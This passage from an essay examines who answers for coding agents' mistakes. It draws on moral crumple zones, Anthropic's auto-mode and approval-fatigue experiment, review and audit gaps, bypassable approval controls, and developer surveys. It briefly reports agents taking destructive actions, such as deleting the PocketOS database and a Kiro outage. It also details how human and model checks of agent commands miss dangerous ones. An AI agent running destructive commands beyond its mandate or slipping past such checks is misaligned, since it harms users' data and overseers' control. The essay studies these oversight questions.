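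In the third case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. The blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had traced it to the software before the public heard about it.

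Elish's cases suggest that it is unfair to blame the nearest person when that person had poor information, or too little time, practice or authority to act on it, and the people who created those conditions attracted less attention. Elish offers no formal test for this, and does not want to excuse everyone who works with a machine. Elish thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable because machines cannot answer to society.

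Dana has one large advantage over a pilot, because she can wait until tomorrow to read an agent's code change without causing harm. Commands are more like flying because they take effect immediately, and PocketOS lost its database within nine seconds. Dana may therefore have good control over the code she merges but poor control over the commands the agent runs while writing it.

### How well people check commands

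Approval prompts are supposed to give Dana control over commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. That figure means little by itself, since most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one ordinary prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a separate model checks each action and the user sees a prompt only in some cases:

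| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

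Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete a real project. But even people who caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did would miss more than half of them.

Many users no longer review permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Since August, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user chose another mode.

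Auto mode probably makes Dana safer, but she also decides less. If the checking model allows a harmful command, she has no chance to refuse it. She can fairly answer for using auto mode near important data, but it would be odd to say that she approved the command.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review Claude's high-stakes actions, such as changes to live systems. Pilots of automated aircraft likewise take over in the hardest cases. Dana might review commands better than the testers did if she only had to check a few important ones a day, but the experiment did not test that.

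Experienced users seem to rely more on watching than on approving. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study from February 2026, says new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and give it more freedom as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more often, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. Interrupting can be a good way to control the agent, but only while somebody is watching.

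### Steering the work

Developers have more control over what an agent sets out to do than over how it does it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished. They made only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each instruction set off about ten actions.

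The deletion at PocketOS was an execution decision. A developer can plan sensibly and still have to answer for a command they would never have put in the plan.

How well people steer depends on what they know. A model rated each user's expertise in the task, not their coding skill. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These figures depend on a model's reading of the transcripts. They also leave out sessions that ran without a person, so they probably understate how much people delegate overall.

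In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in projects the developers had already worked on. The developers resolved about half. They did better when they worked in steps instead of handing over the whole issue, and when they kept refining the agent's work. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models, so the success rate is out of date. The developers also chose how to work, and some may have worked in steps because their issue was easy to divide.

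If expertise gives developers control, heavy use of agents could gradually weaken it, as automation did for the Air France pilots. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) lists the related research question of whether developers who rely on agents for a long time become less able or willing to deal with ethical problems.

### Reviewing the result

Code review was an imperfect check on code even before agents, though it should be where Dana has the most control, because she can take her time. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites a study of 570 review comments at Microsoft in which only 14% were about defects. More suggested ways to improve the code. Finding bugs was therefore a fairly small part of what the reviewers did, though this doesn't show how many they missed. The paper also cites a study of three open-source projects that found more bugs after release in the parts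 where few people had taken part in reviews.

There is also some indirect evidence about agents' changes. Peralta and colleagues inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. Of those that people merged, 15.4% showed explicit involvement by a reviewer and 5.5% showed no visible interaction at all. A third of the rejected ones had no visible reason for rejection. A reviewer can read a change carefully without writing anything, so these figures don't measure how closely reviewers read. A better test, similar to Anthropic's experiment, would be to plant a bug in a large agent-written change and count how many reviewers find it.

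The missing traces could hurt a careful developer. Farrag and Saber compared the product documentation for Copilot's cloud agent, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code with the contracts that govern such tools. Many of the contracts require users to check the agent's output, but the documentation describes no record that would show they did. GitHub's audit log records that somebody submitted a review, but not what the reviewer examined. If Dana spends two hours reviewing a change and Sam approves a similar one in ten seconds, their log entries look alike. After a failure, Dana would struggle to prove that she had been careful.

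### Who sets the controls

Farrag and Saber also examined how these products have an agent's work checked before it goes ahead. Of the 15 mechanisms that can hold work back, 13 are optional or can be bypassed. A project can require a second person's approval, for instance, but somebody has to turn that rule on, and administrators can often bypass it.

A developer's control depends on how the review rules are configured as well as on how closely she pays attention. If Dana's company requires a second approval, a colleague might catch what she misses. If an administrator never turned that rule on, Dana is the only check, and she may not have the authority to change that. The engineer in the Kiro outage may have been in a similar position. Farrag and Saber see a risk of moral crumple zones here, though they studied documents and do not claim to have found anyone who was unfairly blamed.

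They found the clearest mismatch at Cursor. Its terms make the user responsible for evaluating suggestions, but the company also offers a product that can approve pull requests by itself if it rates their risk below a limit the customer has set. In September 2026, GitHub began giving administrators the option to let Copilot's code review approve pull requests too, though this is off by default. Dana's company could therefore have to answer for a change that one agent wrote and another approved. The person who set the risk limit would have had more control over that change than anyone who worked on it.

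### What developers feel they answer for

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) reports a survey conducted in August and September 2026. Of the 242 responses kept, 171 came from regular users of coding agents. Users and non-users agreed almost unanimously that developers should be accountable for an agent's mistakes.

The survey also asked who should do each of 19 tasks. The regular users' answers to five of them show where the final decision and the work behind it come apart:

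| Task | Mostly or only the human | About equally | Mostly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the final judgment that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into pieces that people can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Implementing the change and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |

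Developers want to keep the final decision, but many would let the agent do much of the review that decision depends on. One respondent who found reading an agent's code boring and repetitive said, "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works."

Ververs and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn and their own contacts, and 63% of the respondents who gave a country worked in Germany, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, although Germans and non-Germans gave similar answers. The researchers also studied the writing of four prominent developers who had adopted agents by 2025. All four considered themselves fully accountable however much they delegated, and they still saw splitting up the work for review as a human task.

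Accepting responsibility for code is different from feeling that it is yours. In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) had each participant program with three levels of AI help, from minimal assistance to complete code. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, reports that the study had 30 participants. Participants' sense of possessing the code fell with each increase in the AI's contribution. They also increasingly attributed ownership and responsibility to the AI, and felt less comfortable claiming the code as their own in front of technical reviewers. But they remained about equally willing to accept accountability for production systems and to describe honestly how they had made the code.

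These results only partly fit the instrument view. People who think of an agent as a tool should feel that its output is theirs, as a photographer does about a photograph, but the participants felt less ownership as the AI did more. They still accepted accountability, which suggests that developers can answer for an agent's work without thinking of the agent as part of themselves.

Camargo notes that the studies did not test what people do after a failure. Accepting accountability is easier when the system hasn't broken. Even a sincere promise to take the blame is not evidence of control, because people can feel responsible for something they had little power to prevent.

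Working with a human partner may make developers check AI-generated code more carefully. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) studied 20 computer science students in ten pairs. The students programmed alone with an AI, in pairs where each had a personal AI, and in pairs that shared one. They relied less on AI-generated code when they had a human partner, and least when the pair shared an AI. When sharing, they also felt more responsible for understanding a suggestion before using it. Some said they used the AI more responsibly because their partner could see what they were doing.

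The AI in that study could offer help without being asked, but only under preset rules, such as after a period of inactivity. The students were also there to learn, so professionals working with agents might behave differently. But the result matches older explanations of why pair programming works, such as that programmers have to justify their decisions aloud. A product that replaces the human partner also removes someone whose presence made the developer more careful.

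### Whether the description changes who gets blamed

If people blame an agent more when they think of it as a separate actor, then calling it a "teammate" could lead them to blame its developers too little. The best-known early experiment on this, Epstein and colleagues' *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), started from an AI-generated portrait that had sold at auction for $432,000. The researchers described an AI system to some people as a tool and to others as an agent. The wording changed how human the system seemed, and with it how people divided credit and responsibility among the artist, the technologists and the AI.

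More recent experiments varied the situation instead of the wording. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people. Participants considered a harmful mistake made by a team of two, without being told which member had caused it. They held a human more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human and the scenario made clear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers think people see an AI as having less freedom to choose and so look to the human for an explanation.

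*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) suggests the opposite. In one of its experiments, either a human instructed an AI to carry out a hack, or an AI instructed a human. When the one carrying out the hack had moderate freedom, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the AI.

This may be because nobody in the first study knew who had caused the mistake, while participants in the second knew who had carried out the act. If the same holds for software, Dana could be blamed more when a log names only her than when it shows what she asked for and what the agent did. The pair-programmer arrangement usually produces logs that name only the developer.

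That is still a guess, because none of these experiments tested programmers with their own coding agents. To measure the effect of the word "teammate", researchers could show developers the same deleted database and logs, calling the agent a tool for half of them and a teammate for the other half.

### Developers who could have said no

One objection is that nobody has to use a coding agent. A developer who chooses to work with one knows that it makes mistakes, and can write the code by hand instead. Pilots and reactor operators had no such choice once an emergency had begun.

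The objection works well against some developers. If Dana runs an agent with every check turned off on a laptop that holds production passwords, she had plenty of control and chose to give it up. The same is true of a freelancer who chooses the tool, its settings and the credentials on the machine. Neither seems to have had as little control as the operators at Three Mile Island.

Employees often have less choice. Amazon's leaders set a target for weekly use of Kiro. Anthropic reports that its customer Garner Health used company-managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. One respondent told Ververs and colleagues that they wanted to do some work alone "without being judged for working slower than with an agent". Sam could refuse to use agents and still have to review the changes that Dana's agent writes.

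Someone who freely chooses to use a tool is still responsible for only some of what happens next. People who choose to drive accept certain risks, but few people would blame a driver whose brakes failed because of a manufacturing fault. Similarly, Dana can answer for the task she set, the credentials she left within reach and the change she merged without reading. She has much less to answer for if an administrator gave her role too many permissions, or if a hosting company's API deleted the backups without requiring confirmation.
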